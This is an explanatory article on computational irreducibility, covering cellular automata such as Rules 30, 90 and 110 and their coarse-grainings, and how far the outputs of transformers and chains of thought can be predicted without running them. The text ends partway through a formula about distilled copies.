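# Computational irreducibility and the predictability of neural networks

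## What computational irreducibility means

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with substantially less computation than running it. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram formulated the idea in the 1980s while experimenting with simple programs on a grid, and philosophers have since applied it to debates about life and the mind. Trained neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems, seem like natural candidates because their developers can read every number inside them but usually still run them to find out what they do.

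A shortcut is a method that gets the outcome with substantially less computation. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) gives the example of counting bacteria after n generations, starting from one, when every bacterium splits in two each generation and none dies. The most literal program performs one addition for each division, which makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 additions. A second program uses the fact that the population doubles each generation and multiplies by two n times. A third computes 2^n directly by repeated squaring (2, 4, 16, 256 and so on), which takes about log n multiplications. For 64 generations, the three programs need roughly 18 billion billion additions, 64 doublings and 6 squarings, respectively.

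The second program still goes through every generation, but it does less work because it tracks one number instead of a whole colony. A shortcut therefore doesn't have to skip any stage of the process. How many steps the third program takes depends on what counts as a step. 2^n has about 0.3n decimal digits, so if writing each digit counts as a step, the program needs at least that many steps, however efficiently it squares. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) lists 2^n in base 10 among the functions that might turn out to be irreducible.

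### Wolfram's claim

Much of theoretical physics consists of shortcuts. For example, a formula gives the position of an idealised planet a million years from now without tracing the orbits in between. Wolfram claims that many processes, perhaps most of the complicated ones, have no such shortcut.

Wolfram came to computational irreducibility through cellular automata, which are grids of cells updated in steps by a fixed rule that depends only on neighbouring cells. One of them, Rule 30, uses a table of eight entries to update a row of black and white cells. Starting from a single black cell, it produces a large, irregular pattern. In Pioneer Works' *Picture This*, Wolfram recalls that he had published small pictures of Rule 30 a couple of years before June 1984, but recognised what they showed only when he saw a large one.

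Wolfram (1985) gave the argument in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*. He reasoned that a shortcut for predicting a physical system requires a more sophisticated computation than the system itself performs. But a computer is also a physical system, and it cannot compute its own results faster than it already does. So if a system can act as a general-purpose computer, no general method can predict its behavior faster than direct simulation. He suggested that "computational reducibility may well be the exception rather than the rule". In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram extended the claim to nature at large and defined irreducibility as prediction taking "almost as many steps of computation" as the system's own evolution. The word "almost" allows for small savings, but Tabatabaei Ghomi omits it when quoting the sentence.

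The bacteria example shows a gap in the argument. A laptop is a general-purpose computer, yet when it runs the literal bacteria program, an enormous shortcut exists. Universality (the ability to run any program) implies only that no single method speeds up everything such a machine could do. Zwirn and Delahaye prove a version of this, in which no method can speed up all of a universal machine's computations by more than a small, logarithmic amount. Showing that a particular process has no shortcut takes a further step, for which Wolfram relies on a conjecture, his Principle of Computational Equivalence. From it he concludes that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple will tend to be irreducible. He knows of one class of systems that look complicated but are reducible, and he "strongly" suspects that such systems are very rare.

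Zwirn and Delahaye also turn the intuition into something one could in principle prove. Let f(n) be the state after n steps. They call f irreducible if every program that computes f(n) for all n must produce, along the way and in order, data from which each earlier state can be recovered with negligible computation. The definition doesn't require the exact states f(1), f(2), up to f(n−1), because a program could pass through slightly altered versions of them and convert only the last one. From this definition they derive that no such program is faster than the step-by-step run by more than a constant factor. A constant speedup, such as that from a computer twice as fast, does not count as a shortcut. The definition asks for a single program that works for every n because, for any one value of n, the fastest program just prints a stored answer.

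They leave it as an open problem whether any explicit process meets this definition. Their candidates include Rule 30, the factorial function and the n-th prime number. The case for widespread irreducibility therefore rests on a conjecture and on many processes for which nobody has found a shortcut.

### What it is not

Irreducibility is different from randomness, although Rule 30's pattern looks random. In the theory of computation, a string counts as random if no program much shorter than the string can print it. The length of the shortest program that prints a string is its Kolmogorov complexity. This measures the size of a description, whereas irreducibility concerns the time it takes to get from the description to the result. Row 1,000 of Rule 30 has 2,001 cells, but a tiny program can print it from the eight-entry table, the single black cell and the number 1,000. A record of 2,001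 coin tosses almost certainly has no short description, but a program that contains the record can print it at once.

*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) conflates computational irreducibility with high Kolmogorov complexity. Its informal definition is the usual one about efficiency, but its formal definition requires the Kolmogorov complexity of the output, given the input, to approach the computational resources that the process consumes. A long process cannot meet this requirement. The input and the program together fully describe the output, so the complexity never rises much above the length of the program, while the running time can grow without limit.

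Chaos is different from computational irreducibility. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow, so a forecaster who measures the start imperfectly soon loses track. The forecaster lacks information, but a formula for the system's later states can still exist, as Wolfram Science's *History [of computational irreducibility]* points out. A standard example is the chaotic rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). The value after n steps is sin²(2^n · arcsin √x₀), where x₀ is the starting value. Each step doubles any error in the angle, so a forecast 50 steps ahead needs about 15 more decimal digits of x₀ than the answer will have. Given those digits, the formula gives the answer without tracing the steps. In a cellular automaton, the cells are exactly black or white, so there is no measurement error to grow, but predicting them may still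 require tracing every step.

Undecidability concerns questions with no time limit. The best-known case is the halting problem, which is to find one algorithm that can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no such algorithm exists. By contrast, the state of a process after a million steps is always decidable, because one can run the process for a million steps. If the process is irreducible, no other method is much faster. Irreducibility and undecidability are connected when a question about a process has no time limit, as in Wolfram's 1985 example of whether a pattern in a cellular automaton will die out or grow for ever. Simulation can show whether the pattern has died out after any chosen number of steps, but in general there is no bound on how long one might have to wait. Even then, as Tabatabaei Ghomi observes,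 the halting theorem rules out only a single method for all cases, and separate methods may still answer large groups of them.

Finally, computational irreducibility means that even someone who knows the rule and the starting state exactly still has to carry out the computation to find the result. People often put unpredictability down to ignorance of the rules instead. According to Wolfram Science, for most of the history of science the normal assumption was that failed predictions meant an inadequate model. Isaac Newton, who had the law of gravitation, was a partial exception. He made a less precise version of the irreducibility point in 1684, when he remarked that working out the motions of many planets at once by easy calculation would exceed, if he was not mistaken, "the force of any human mind".

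### Polynomial time, P-completeness and the worst case

The terms computer scientists use for how much work a problem takes make parts of Wolfram's claim testable. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as n² or n³. The literal bacteria program takes 2^n steps for n generations, which is exponential growth. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes what is computable at all from what is tractable, meaning that the computation required must not grow exponentially with length. A process can be both tractable in this sense and irreducible. Simulating a one-dimensional cellular automaton for t steps takes about t² operations, and whether anyone can do it with far fewer is an open question.

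Splitting a job among many processors can finish it sooner. For example, enough processors can add 1,024 numbers in ten rounds by summing pairs in each round. Some problems seem hard to speed up this way. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* (Moore and Nordahl, 1997) describes the standard example, which is to find the output of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates given the values of its inputs. There is no obvious way to do this without going through the circuit level by level. The problem is P-complete, which means that it can be solved in polynomial time and that every other polynomial-time problem can be translated into it with little computation. A drastically faster parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore give the same gain for all of them. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Wolfram likewise suspects that Rule 30 has no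 parallel shortcuts, but he knows no way to prove it.

P-completeness is therefore the closest thing to a proof of irreducibility that researchers can obtain, but it falls well short of one. It depends on an unproven assumption, and it excludes only drastic parallel savings, such as reducing a million steps to a few hundred. For the simulated gases they studied, Moore and Nordahl conjecture that no parallel method could simulate a million steps in a thousand rounds, but they have not proved it.

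It is also a worst-case claim, so one family of hard inputs is enough to make it true. The proofs construct such inputs, which are starting states that behave like circuits. An average-case claim covers typical inputs from a stated distribution, and a problem can be hard in the worst case but easier on average. For example, diffusion-limited aggregation, a model of growth in which wandering particles stick to a cluster, is P-complete, but Moore and Nordahl cite a parallel algorithm that on average is faster than step-by-step simulation by a polynomial factor. Definitions of irreducibility differ on which inputs they cover. The definition in the 2025 agency paper requires that there be no shortcuts on "almost all inputs", which a P-completeness proof cannot establish.

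### Neural networks as visible processes

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes an input, such as an image or text, as a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies the list by a table of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. A forward pass is one computation from input to output with the weights held fixed.

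Training sets the weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent calculates small changes to all the weights at once that would lower the loss, applies them, and repeats. Each update is w_(t+1) = w_t − η∇L(w_t), where w_t stands for all the weights after t updates, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. There are therefore two processes to predict, the forward pass through the network's layers and the sequence of updates during training.

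Mathematics and code specify a neural network completely, and anyone who holds the files can inspect both. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with physics, where a theory may fail to match the material object. The mathematics limits prediction because it involves millions to trillions of weights, many nested nonlinear functions, and gradient descent on a loss surface that is not a simple bowl. Real training data add further complications. Companies often keep their weights secret, but publishing them would remove that obstacle.

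Zwirn and Delahaye's definition does not apply directly to a single trained network, because it concerns what happens as n grows and the network has a fixed number of layers. In principle, a gigantic table of stored answers could replace the network. In practice, the useful comparison is between the amount of arithmetic in a forward pass and the amount in a method for predicting its output.

*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), a paper on network design, argues that a system that has learned to compute something will probably have found the way that takes the least computation, so no easier simulation remains. A system trained to reproduce the currents in a network of resistors, for example, would learn something like Ohm's law rather than track electrons. This is plausible, but ordinary training does not reward using less computation. A standard network performs the same number of multiplications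 on a trivial input as on a difficult one, so some of its work may be unnecessary, and a predictor could skip it.

Other researchers are optimistic about predicting aggregate behavior. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues for a "mechanics" of learning that predicts coarse statistics of training, weights and performance. Even if there were no shortcut to a network's exact outputs, its averages could still follow a simple law, as those of a gas do. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) calls Wolfram's message misleading on these grounds, since the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, is simple even though the motion of air molecules is hopelessly complicated. That overstates the conflict. Both descriptions can be true of the same air, because the gas law gives its pressure but doesn't help locate a particular molecule.

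The first question about a neural network is whether any predictor simpler than the network exists. If one does, the next questions are what it predicts, how precise its predictions are, and how much computation it takes compared with running the network itself. It might predict the exact output for one input, the weights at the end of training, or the average loss of a larger model.

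## Cellular automata: what has been proved and what can still be predicted

The simplest cellular automata, which Wolfram called elementary, consist of one row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). A cell's new colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns the middle cell a new colour for each colouring, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. The eight outputs, read as a binary number, give each rule its name.

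| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A pattern that starts from one black cell can widen by one cell on each side at every step. Row t therefore has up to 2t + 1 cells, and computing every row up to it takes about t² cell updates. Many rules allow a much faster method. Zwirn and Delahaye give the example of Rule 158. Its picture looks intricate, but each row is a short repeated string, with one version for odd rows and another for even rows. Anyone who knows this can write down row t in about t operations. They saw no comparable method for Rule 30 or Rule 110.

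### Rule 90 has a shortcut

Rule 90 makes a cell black when exactly one of its two neighbours is black. This amounts to adding the values of the two neighbours and keeping the remainder after division by 2. The same addition without the remainder step builds Pascal's triangle.

Suppose only the cell at position 0 starts black. After t steps, the additions at position x give the number of paths from 0 to x that move one cell left or right at each step. Each path makes (t+x)/2 moves to the right, so the number of paths is the binomial coefficient C(t, (t+x)/2), which counts the ways to choose which of the t moves go right. The cell is black if this number is odd. If t + x is odd, no path reaches x, so the cell is white.

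A nineteenth-century theorem of Édouard Lucas makes it unnecessary to calculate the binomial coefficient. C(t, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k is in a place where t also has a 1. For t = 10, the binary form is 1010. At x = 6, k is 8, or 1000 in binary. Its single 1 matches a 1 in 1010, so the cell is black, and C(10, 8) = 45 is odd. At x = 2, k is 6, or 0110, which has a 1 in the fours place, where 1010 has a 0. The cell is therefore white, and C(10, 6) = 210 is even.

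At step 1,000,000, the shortcut requires comparing two 20-digit binary numbers, while running the automaton that far takes about a trillion cell updates. The answer is exact, and the method extends to other starting rows because the patterns from separate black cells add together, again keeping only the remainder. After 1,024 steps, for example, a cell's colour depends on just two starting cells, the ones 1,024 places to its left and right. After t steps, it depends on at most t + 1 starting cells, which is still far less work than t² updates.

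The same formula works for some other rules, but only from some starting rows. The reference article *Rule 158* lists seven rules, including 146 and 154, that produce the same rows as Rule 90 from a single black cell. Rule 90 never produces two adjacent black cells from that start, and these rules differ from it only in how they treat adjacent black cells. The formula fails when Rule 146 starts from a random row, because that row already contains adjacent black cells.

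### Rule 110 is universal

Rule 110 produces small structures that travel across a regular background and collide. In 2004 Matthew Cook published a proof that these collisions can carry out any computation if the structures are suitably arranged in the starting row. Rule 110 is therefore universal, and questions about it with no time limit, such as whether a certain structure will ever appear, are undecidable in general.

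Cook's construction could take exponentially more steps to imitate a machine than the machine itself took, so universality alone implied little about how hard it is to predict Rule 110 for a fixed number of steps. In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods gave a construction whose slowdown is only polynomial. It follows that finding the colour of a given cell after t steps, from a given starting row, is P-complete. If P-complete problems are inherently sequential, as is usually assumed, no parallel method can drastically speed up Rule 110 for every starting row.

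The polynomial slowdown also implies, without any unproved assumption, that Rule 110 has no formula like Rule 90's that works for all starting rows. The time needed to evaluate Rule 90's formula grows with the number of digits in t, not with t itself. Some problems provably take exponential time by any method, and such a problem can be encoded in a fairly short starting row for Rule 110. A formula as fast as Rule 90's would solve it in less time than it requires.

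These proofs don't rule out smaller savings, such as a method that takes t^1.5 operations where simulation takes t². They also cover only the worst case, so predictions may be easier when the starting row is random or has a single black cell. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2004) calls Rule 110 irreducible because it is universal. This claim is stronger than what the theorems prove, and Zwirn and Delahaye consider Rule 110 only a candidate for irreducibility.

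### Rule 30 and the missing proof

Rule 30's formula for a single step is nearly as simple as Rule 90's. The new colour is the left neighbour's colour, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. But because of the "or", Rule 30 lacks the additivity that makes Rule 90 easy to predict. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten report in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) that nobody knows a shortcut for finding the colour of an arbitrary cell in Rule 30's pattern.

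In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three open questions about the column directly below the starting cell. Does the column ever settle into a repeating cycle? Do black and white occur equally often in the long run? Does computing its n-th cell take at least on the order of n operations? The third question comes closest to irreducibility, but proving that the answer is yes would not establish it, because the proof would still allow a method that takes about n operations, far fewer than the roughly n² that simulation takes.

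Such a shortcut does exist near the edges of the pattern. The cells that stay a fixed number of places in from the left edge form a diagonal line. Each new cell on this diagonal depends only on the previous cell there and on the two diagonals just outside it. The outermost diagonal is always black. Once the two outer diagonals repeat, the next one must eventually repeat too, because its inputs repeat and its cells have only two possible colours. Its period is at most double theirs. Ten places in from the edge, the colours therefore end up repeating with a period of at most 1,024 steps, so simulating a narrow strip for a few thousand steps is enough to find the colour at step one billion. But the bound doubles with every place further in, which makes the method useless for the centre column.

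Proving that the rest of the pattern has no shortcut would require a formal definition of irreducibility, such as the one Zwirn and Delahaye chose after rejecting several others. One rejected definition required the Kolmogorov complexity of the rows to grow as fast as that of the step number. An automaton that only adds a black cell at each end of a black bar meets this requirement, yet it is easy to predict. Another used logical depth, Charles Bennett's measure of how long the shortest program for a string takes to print it. This fails for a process that outputs a single 0 or 1 at each step, because neither digit is deep, even if finding the millionth one takes a lot of computation. Zwirn and Delahaye concluded that irreducibility is a property of how successive states are related, not of any single state.

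Under their final definition, every program must produce intermediate data from which each earlier row can be recovered with negligible computation. Let T(n) be the time the fastest step-by-step simulation takes to reach row n, so T(n)/n is its average time per row. Formally, one fixed converter must recover every row, and the number of steps it takes for row n, F(n), must become negligible compared with T(n)/n as n grows.

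*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) loosened this limit. Rule 30 takes about n steps per row on average, and a converter needs about n steps to write the row out, so its running time can't be negligible by comparison. The revised version allows F(n) to be proportional to the average number of steps, measured with the fastest program of any kind. It also separates strong from ordinary irreducibility. Strong irreducibility requires every program to pass through such data for every n, while the ordinary kind requires this only for infinitely many n. Ordinary irreducibility therefore covers a process that does hard work on odd steps and prints 1 on even ones.

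In 2013 Zwirn still listed it as an open problem to prove any of the candidates irreducible.

### Searching for shortcuts by machine

Where there is no proof, researchers can search for shortcuts and count how often they fail to find one. Zenil and colleagues did this with Turing machines, simple devices that read and write symbols on a tape according to a fixed table. They ran all 2,985,984 machines of one type, with three states and two symbols, on 21 inputs for up to 1,000 steps each. Some runs had not finished by then, so they used a function-finding program to guess formulas for the missing outputs, running times and amounts of tape from the results of the finished runs.

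After removing duplicates, the team selected 1,684 machines for this test. In the first round, the program got 45 wrong and missed values for another 108. After an improvement, it failed on eight (0.47%) and made no wrong guesses. Those eight machines had some of the longest runs, up to 894,481,409 steps, and outputs that grew extremely fast. In a sample of 30,955 larger machines, the program failed on 69 in the first round, 40 of them through wrong guesses. One formula fitted sixteen running times in a row but then predicted 45,925 steps for a run that took 43,739.

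This is only weak evidence against the claim that irreducibility is common. Most tiny machines do something plainly simple, and Wolfram's conjecture concerns systems that don't look simple. The eight failures don't show that those machines are irreducible, because another program might find formulas for them. The way the team wrote the outputs also mattered. One machine printed alternating 1s and 0s, an obvious pattern, but in decimal the outputs became 1, 2, 5, 10, 21, 42 and so on, for which the program found a more complicated formula.

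### Predicting a summary of the row

Everything so far concerns the exact colours of cells. Coarse-graining means replacing a system's detailed state with a summary and predicting only the summary. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested whether such summaries of elementary automata follow rules of their own.

Israeli and Goldenfeld divide the row into blocks of N cells, called supercells, and choose a projection P, which assigns one colour to every possible block. The projected row is N times shorter. They then look for a second automaton B that predicts the projected row, with one step of B standing for N steps of the original automaton A. The condition is

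P(A^N(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = B(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃))

for all blocks x₁, x₂ and x₃, where A^N gives the middle block after N steps. In words, running A for N steps and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and running B for one step. If two sets of blocks have the same summary now but different summaries N steps later, that projection fails and the search moves on to another.

Rule 146 shows how this can work. From a random row it produces a complicated, random-looking pattern. We can summarise the pattern by grouping cells in threes and colouring a group black only if all three cells are black. Under the rule, three adjacent cells can be black only if the five cells centred on them were all black one step earlier. A black triplet therefore requires nine black cells three steps earlier, which form three adjacent black triplets. Viewed every three steps, the summary follows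 Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both neighbours were black. Rule 128 is trivial to predict because black regions shrink from both ends at a constant rate.

The prediction is exact for every starting row and any number of steps. Each block is affected only by its neighbours, so checking the 512 possible arrangements of nine cells covers every case. Zenil and colleagues doubt that the prediction always holds because nobody can test all starting rows and all times, but this check makes such testing unnecessary. The summary, however, contains little information. From a random starting row, the chance that a given triplet is black after three steps is 1 in 512, and after 30 steps it is 1 in 2^63. The forecast is soon that almost no triplets are black, which is true but leaves out nearly all of the pattern.

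Other summaries are more informative. Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic, in which a black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2006) groups the cells in pairs and records only whether each pair contains zero, one or two cars. The resulting three-colour automaton tracks stretches of empty road, flowing traffic and jams, but loses the positions of cars within pairs.

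### Which rules have a coarse-graining

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents under swapping left with right or black with white. They suspected that they failed on these rules because they lacked computing power, not because no coarse-graining exists. There are 2^(2^N) ways to assign one of two colours to each possible block of N cells, which is 65,536 for blocks of four cells but about 3.4 × 10^38 for blocks of seven.

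Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop, using an algorithm that abandons a partial colouring as soon as it breaks the coarse-graining condition. They looked for coarse-grainings from one elementary rule to another and found 56 new ones, all with blocks of five or six cells. The same 16 rules still had none. Nobody has a method for proving that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size, so Song and Grochow leave open whether these 16 have one.

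These 16 are harder to coarse-grain than most because they can produce every block of cells, whereas many of the known coarse-grainings rely on a block that the automaton can never produce. Those coarse-grainings colour that block black and all others white, which leads to Rule 0, where every cell turns white after one step. In Rule 30, a cell's new colour always reverses when its left neighbour's colour reverses, so one can take any row and fill in, from right to left, a row that would have produced it. Every block can therefore appear at any time. The same argument, mirrored where necessary, applies to all 16 exceptions.

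This weakens one of Israeli and Goldenfeld's reasons for expecting that almost every automaton has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale. In random samples, they found that the share of automata with at least one impossible block approaches 100% as the blocks grow, but this result doesn't cover automata without impossible blocks. In a second experiment that didn't depend on such blocks, they found that random automata with more compressible rule tables were more likely to have a coarse-graining. The rule table for large blocks is always highly compressible, since the original eight-entry table generates it, but it remains a conjecture that the result for random tables carries over to real automata.

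The lack of a known coarse-graining is also not evidence that a rule is irreducible. Rule 154 is one of the 16 rules with no known coarse-graining, yet when it starts from a single black cell, the same exact formula describes it and Rule 90. Rule 110 has several coarse-grainings even though it is universal.

### What happens with Rule 110, and what the summaries lose

Rule 110 has 64 possible blocks of six cells, and Israeli and Goldenfeld could merge two of them to get an automaton with 63 colours. With blocks of twelve cells, they eliminated 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks, or about 28%. The resulting automata keep almost everything that affects the later pattern, so predicting them is about as hard as predicting Rule 110 itself.

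Israeli and Goldenfeld also found a coarse-graining from Rule 110 to Rule 0. The block 01010 can appear in the starting row, but Rule 110 never produces it. Colouring this block black and all others white gives a summary that is entirely white after the first step and stays that way. This proves that a universal automaton can have a predictable summary, though the prediction is only that one block won't reappear. They concede that the example is trivial and offer a better one in a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. A four-colour summary of it never changes and shows three kinds of persistent structure, but leaves out the more complicated activity. Albert and Culik had left parts of the update table blank, and the result depends on how Israeli and Goldenfeld filled them in.

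The 63-colour summary and the Rule 0 summary differ in the kind of information they discard. Some information is irrelevant to the long-term future. In Rule 146, for example, certain pairs of six-cell blocks differ at first, but the effects of the difference die out after a few steps, so a summary can merge them without changing any long-term prediction. Other differences in Rule 146 are relevant because their effects can spread without limit. Replacing one triplet that is not all black with another can have this result, although the Rule 128 forecast stays exactly the same. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that a complex rule can turn into a simple one only by losing relevant information, which no amount of computation on the summary can recover.

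They conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, because physicists usually want only coarse information. Their results support the more limited claim that an automaton can be very hard to predict in detail but easy to predict in summary. The easily predicted summary may not include anything people want to know, and for Rule 110 it mostly doesn't.

These results are compatible with Wolfram's own position. Israeli and Goldenfeld cite his remark in *A New Kind of Science* that many irreducible systems have "pockets of reducibility", and he has since argued that every irreducible system contains infinitely many of them. He called the savings they offer superficial. In Rule 110, for example, a lookup table that advances the row N steps at a time no longer needs entries for impossible blocks after the first N steps. For N = 21, this shrinks the table to about 3% of its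 full size. The saving is a constant factor for any given N, so it isn't a shortcut in Zwirn and Delahaye's sense. However, the share of impossible blocks was still rising at the largest sizes Israeli and Goldenfeld tested, and they argue that "superficial" would be the wrong word if it approached 100%.

The pockets also limit which questions can be answered with little computation. The automaton's rule determines which projections satisfy the condition, and an observer can choose only among those.

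## Computing a network's output without running the network

Elementary cellular automata have tiny rules and can run for any number of steps, while a trained language model has a rule with billions of weights, but each run passes through a small, fixed number of layers. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a list of numbers. In every layer, an attention step gives each position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a feed-forward step multiplies each position's list by tables of weights. After the last layer, the network turns the final position's list into a probability for every token that could come next.

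A shortcut has to take less computation than running the network. Running it takes about two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 billion operations per token. Attention adds more, especially in long texts, and some models need fewer because they use only some of their weights for each token.

A 1,000-token prompt therefore requires about 14 trillion operations, and so does a 1,000-token reply. But the reply takes much longer, because the model can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel in one forward pass but generates the reply one token at a time. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

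### A single pass is shallow

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a limit on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and about log n bits of precision, where n is the input length, can solve only problems in the class TC0. For a million tokens, log n is about 20 bits, enough to point to any position in the text. TC0 consists of the problems that can be solved by a certain kind of circuit, made of AND, OR and NOT gates and threshold gates, which check whether enough of their inputs are 1. A gate may have any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow as a fixed power of n, but the depth, which is the longest path from an input to the output, must stay constant as n grows.

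Proofs of this kind go through the network layer by layer. As Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, one builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer and then joins the circuits together. The averages in the attention steps require threshold gates, which can add n numbers in constant depth. Since the number of layers doesn't depend on the input, neither does the total depth. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond anything practical.

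Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, which tightens the limit. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that circuits without threshold gates can then compute everything the transformer computes in one pass. Such circuits cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of 1s.

With enough processors, anyone can get the output of a single pass in a fixed number of rounds. Most researchers believe that some polynomial-time problems resist drastic parallel speedups. If so, predicting that output cannot be P-complete, and no log-precision transformer can solve every instance of a P-complete problem in one pass. P-complete problems include evaluating logic circuits and checking whether an arbitrary grammar can generate a given string. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still possible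 even that TC0 equals all of polynomial time.

The circuit in the proof reproduces every multiplication and addition in the forward pass, so it requires at least as much computation as running the network. It still performs all 14 billion operations per token, though many of them can happen at the same time.

A computation can also take few operations without being shallow. In Rule 90, the automaton with an exact formula, a cell is black after 1,023 steps if an odd number of 1,024 particular starting cells were black. A simple program can compute this with about a thousand additions, but a fixed-precision transformer cannot do the same in one pass for every number of steps, because it would have to determine whether the number of black cells is odd or even in arbitrarily long strings.

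These are worst-case results about exact answers, and they apply as inputs grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may still solve the same problems easily when the input is short.

### Written reasoning makes the computation deep

The limit no longer holds once a model can use its own output as input. Current language models often write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. Generating each token of the chain takes a full forward pass, and the next pass can use that token from its first layer onwards. A chain of T tokens therefore allows about T times as many consecutive operations as a single pass.

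Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant depth can evaluate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens. In their construction, each token is the value of one gate, and the numbers that mark each position in the text store the circuit's wiring. To write the next token, the transformer uses attention to look up the values of the gate's inputs, which are already in the text, and then applies AND, OR or NOT in the feed-forward step.

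They also trained small transformers on problems that seem to need many consecutive steps. In one, the network had to work out the combined effect of a sequence of shuffles of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions. With a chain of thought that listed the result after each shuffle, even networks with few layers learned the task.

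How much the chain helps depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared chains whose length grows at different rates with the input length n:

- With about log n tokens, transformers gain very little.
- With about n tokens, they can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input once and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in.
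- With a number of tokens that grows as some power of n, they can solve exactly the problems that are solvable in polynomial time.

The last result implies that predicting the final token of a long chain of reasoning is P-complete in general, as prediction is for Rule 110. Suppose a transformer solves a P-complete problem by writing a chain of polynomial length. The last token is the answer to the problem, so any method that predicts it for every input also solves the problem. The prediction task is itself in P, because running the transformer gives the token in polynomial time. If P-complete problems are inherently sequential, no predictor can be right about every chain while taking drastically fewer consecutive steps than the model.

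Very short chains are an exception. Li and colleagues observe that a parallel machine can try all possible chains at once and keep the one the network would have written. For a chain of ten yes-or-no tokens, the machine checks 1,024 candidates, which takes roughly as long as one pass but about a thousand times as much computation. A chain of 1,000 such tokens has 2^1000 candidates, far too many to check.

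The theorem about polynomial chains covers transformers that someone could build by choosing the weights by hand. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also uses an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design. The theorem doesn't establish whether a trained model's typical chains are anywhere near as hard to predict. Kolaitis and Sengupta call moving from worst-case results to real trained models a central challenge for the field.

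Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, connect chains of thought with Rule 110, P-completeness and Wolfram's irreducibility. They write that finding a cell's state in Rule 110 requires simulating each step in sequence, which is a stronger claim than its P-completeness proves. But in their list of limitations, they acknowledge that a parallel algorithm may handle most cases that come up in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough.

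### Has training already used up the shortcuts?

*The Dragon Hatchling* argues that trained systems, as opposed to specially constructed ones, will already have learned the method that needs the least computation. Its appendix states this as a hypothesis about any efficient attention-based language system built as a network of interacting parts, and gives examples but no proof. If the hypothesis is true, there is no easier way to predict such a system's exact results or even to approximate its behaviour.

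The claim about approximations is especially doubtful because ordinary training doesn't reward saving computation. A network with 7 billion weights will use all of them if that lowers the loss even a little, although a slightly less accurate copy could take much less computation to run.

The output of the paper's own model can also be computed with less arithmetic. About 95% of the numbers in one set of its internal lists are zero. Multiplying a weight by zero contributes nothing, so a program that skips those multiplications gets the same result with less work. A defender could reply that the program that skips them is the real system, and that the hypothesis covers only efficient systems, which standard transformers are not. The hypothesis would then not apply to most of the language models in use.

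### Smaller and rougher copies

Developers commonly use three methods to make a copy of a network that takes fewer resources to run, and each tests the argument. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory they need to a quarter, but the number of multiplications stays the same, so the saving comes from making each operation less demanding. Pruning removes weights or whole parts of the network. Distillation trains a smaller network to reproduce the larger one's output probabilities.

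How good the copy has to be depends on how close the network's decision was. Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, worked out how far a copy's probabilities can drift before its most likely token might change. The distance in question is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If the original network gives its two most likely tokens the probabilities a and b, the copy is certain to have the same top token as long as the divergence is below

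a · ln(2a/(a+b)) + b · ln(2b/(a+b)).

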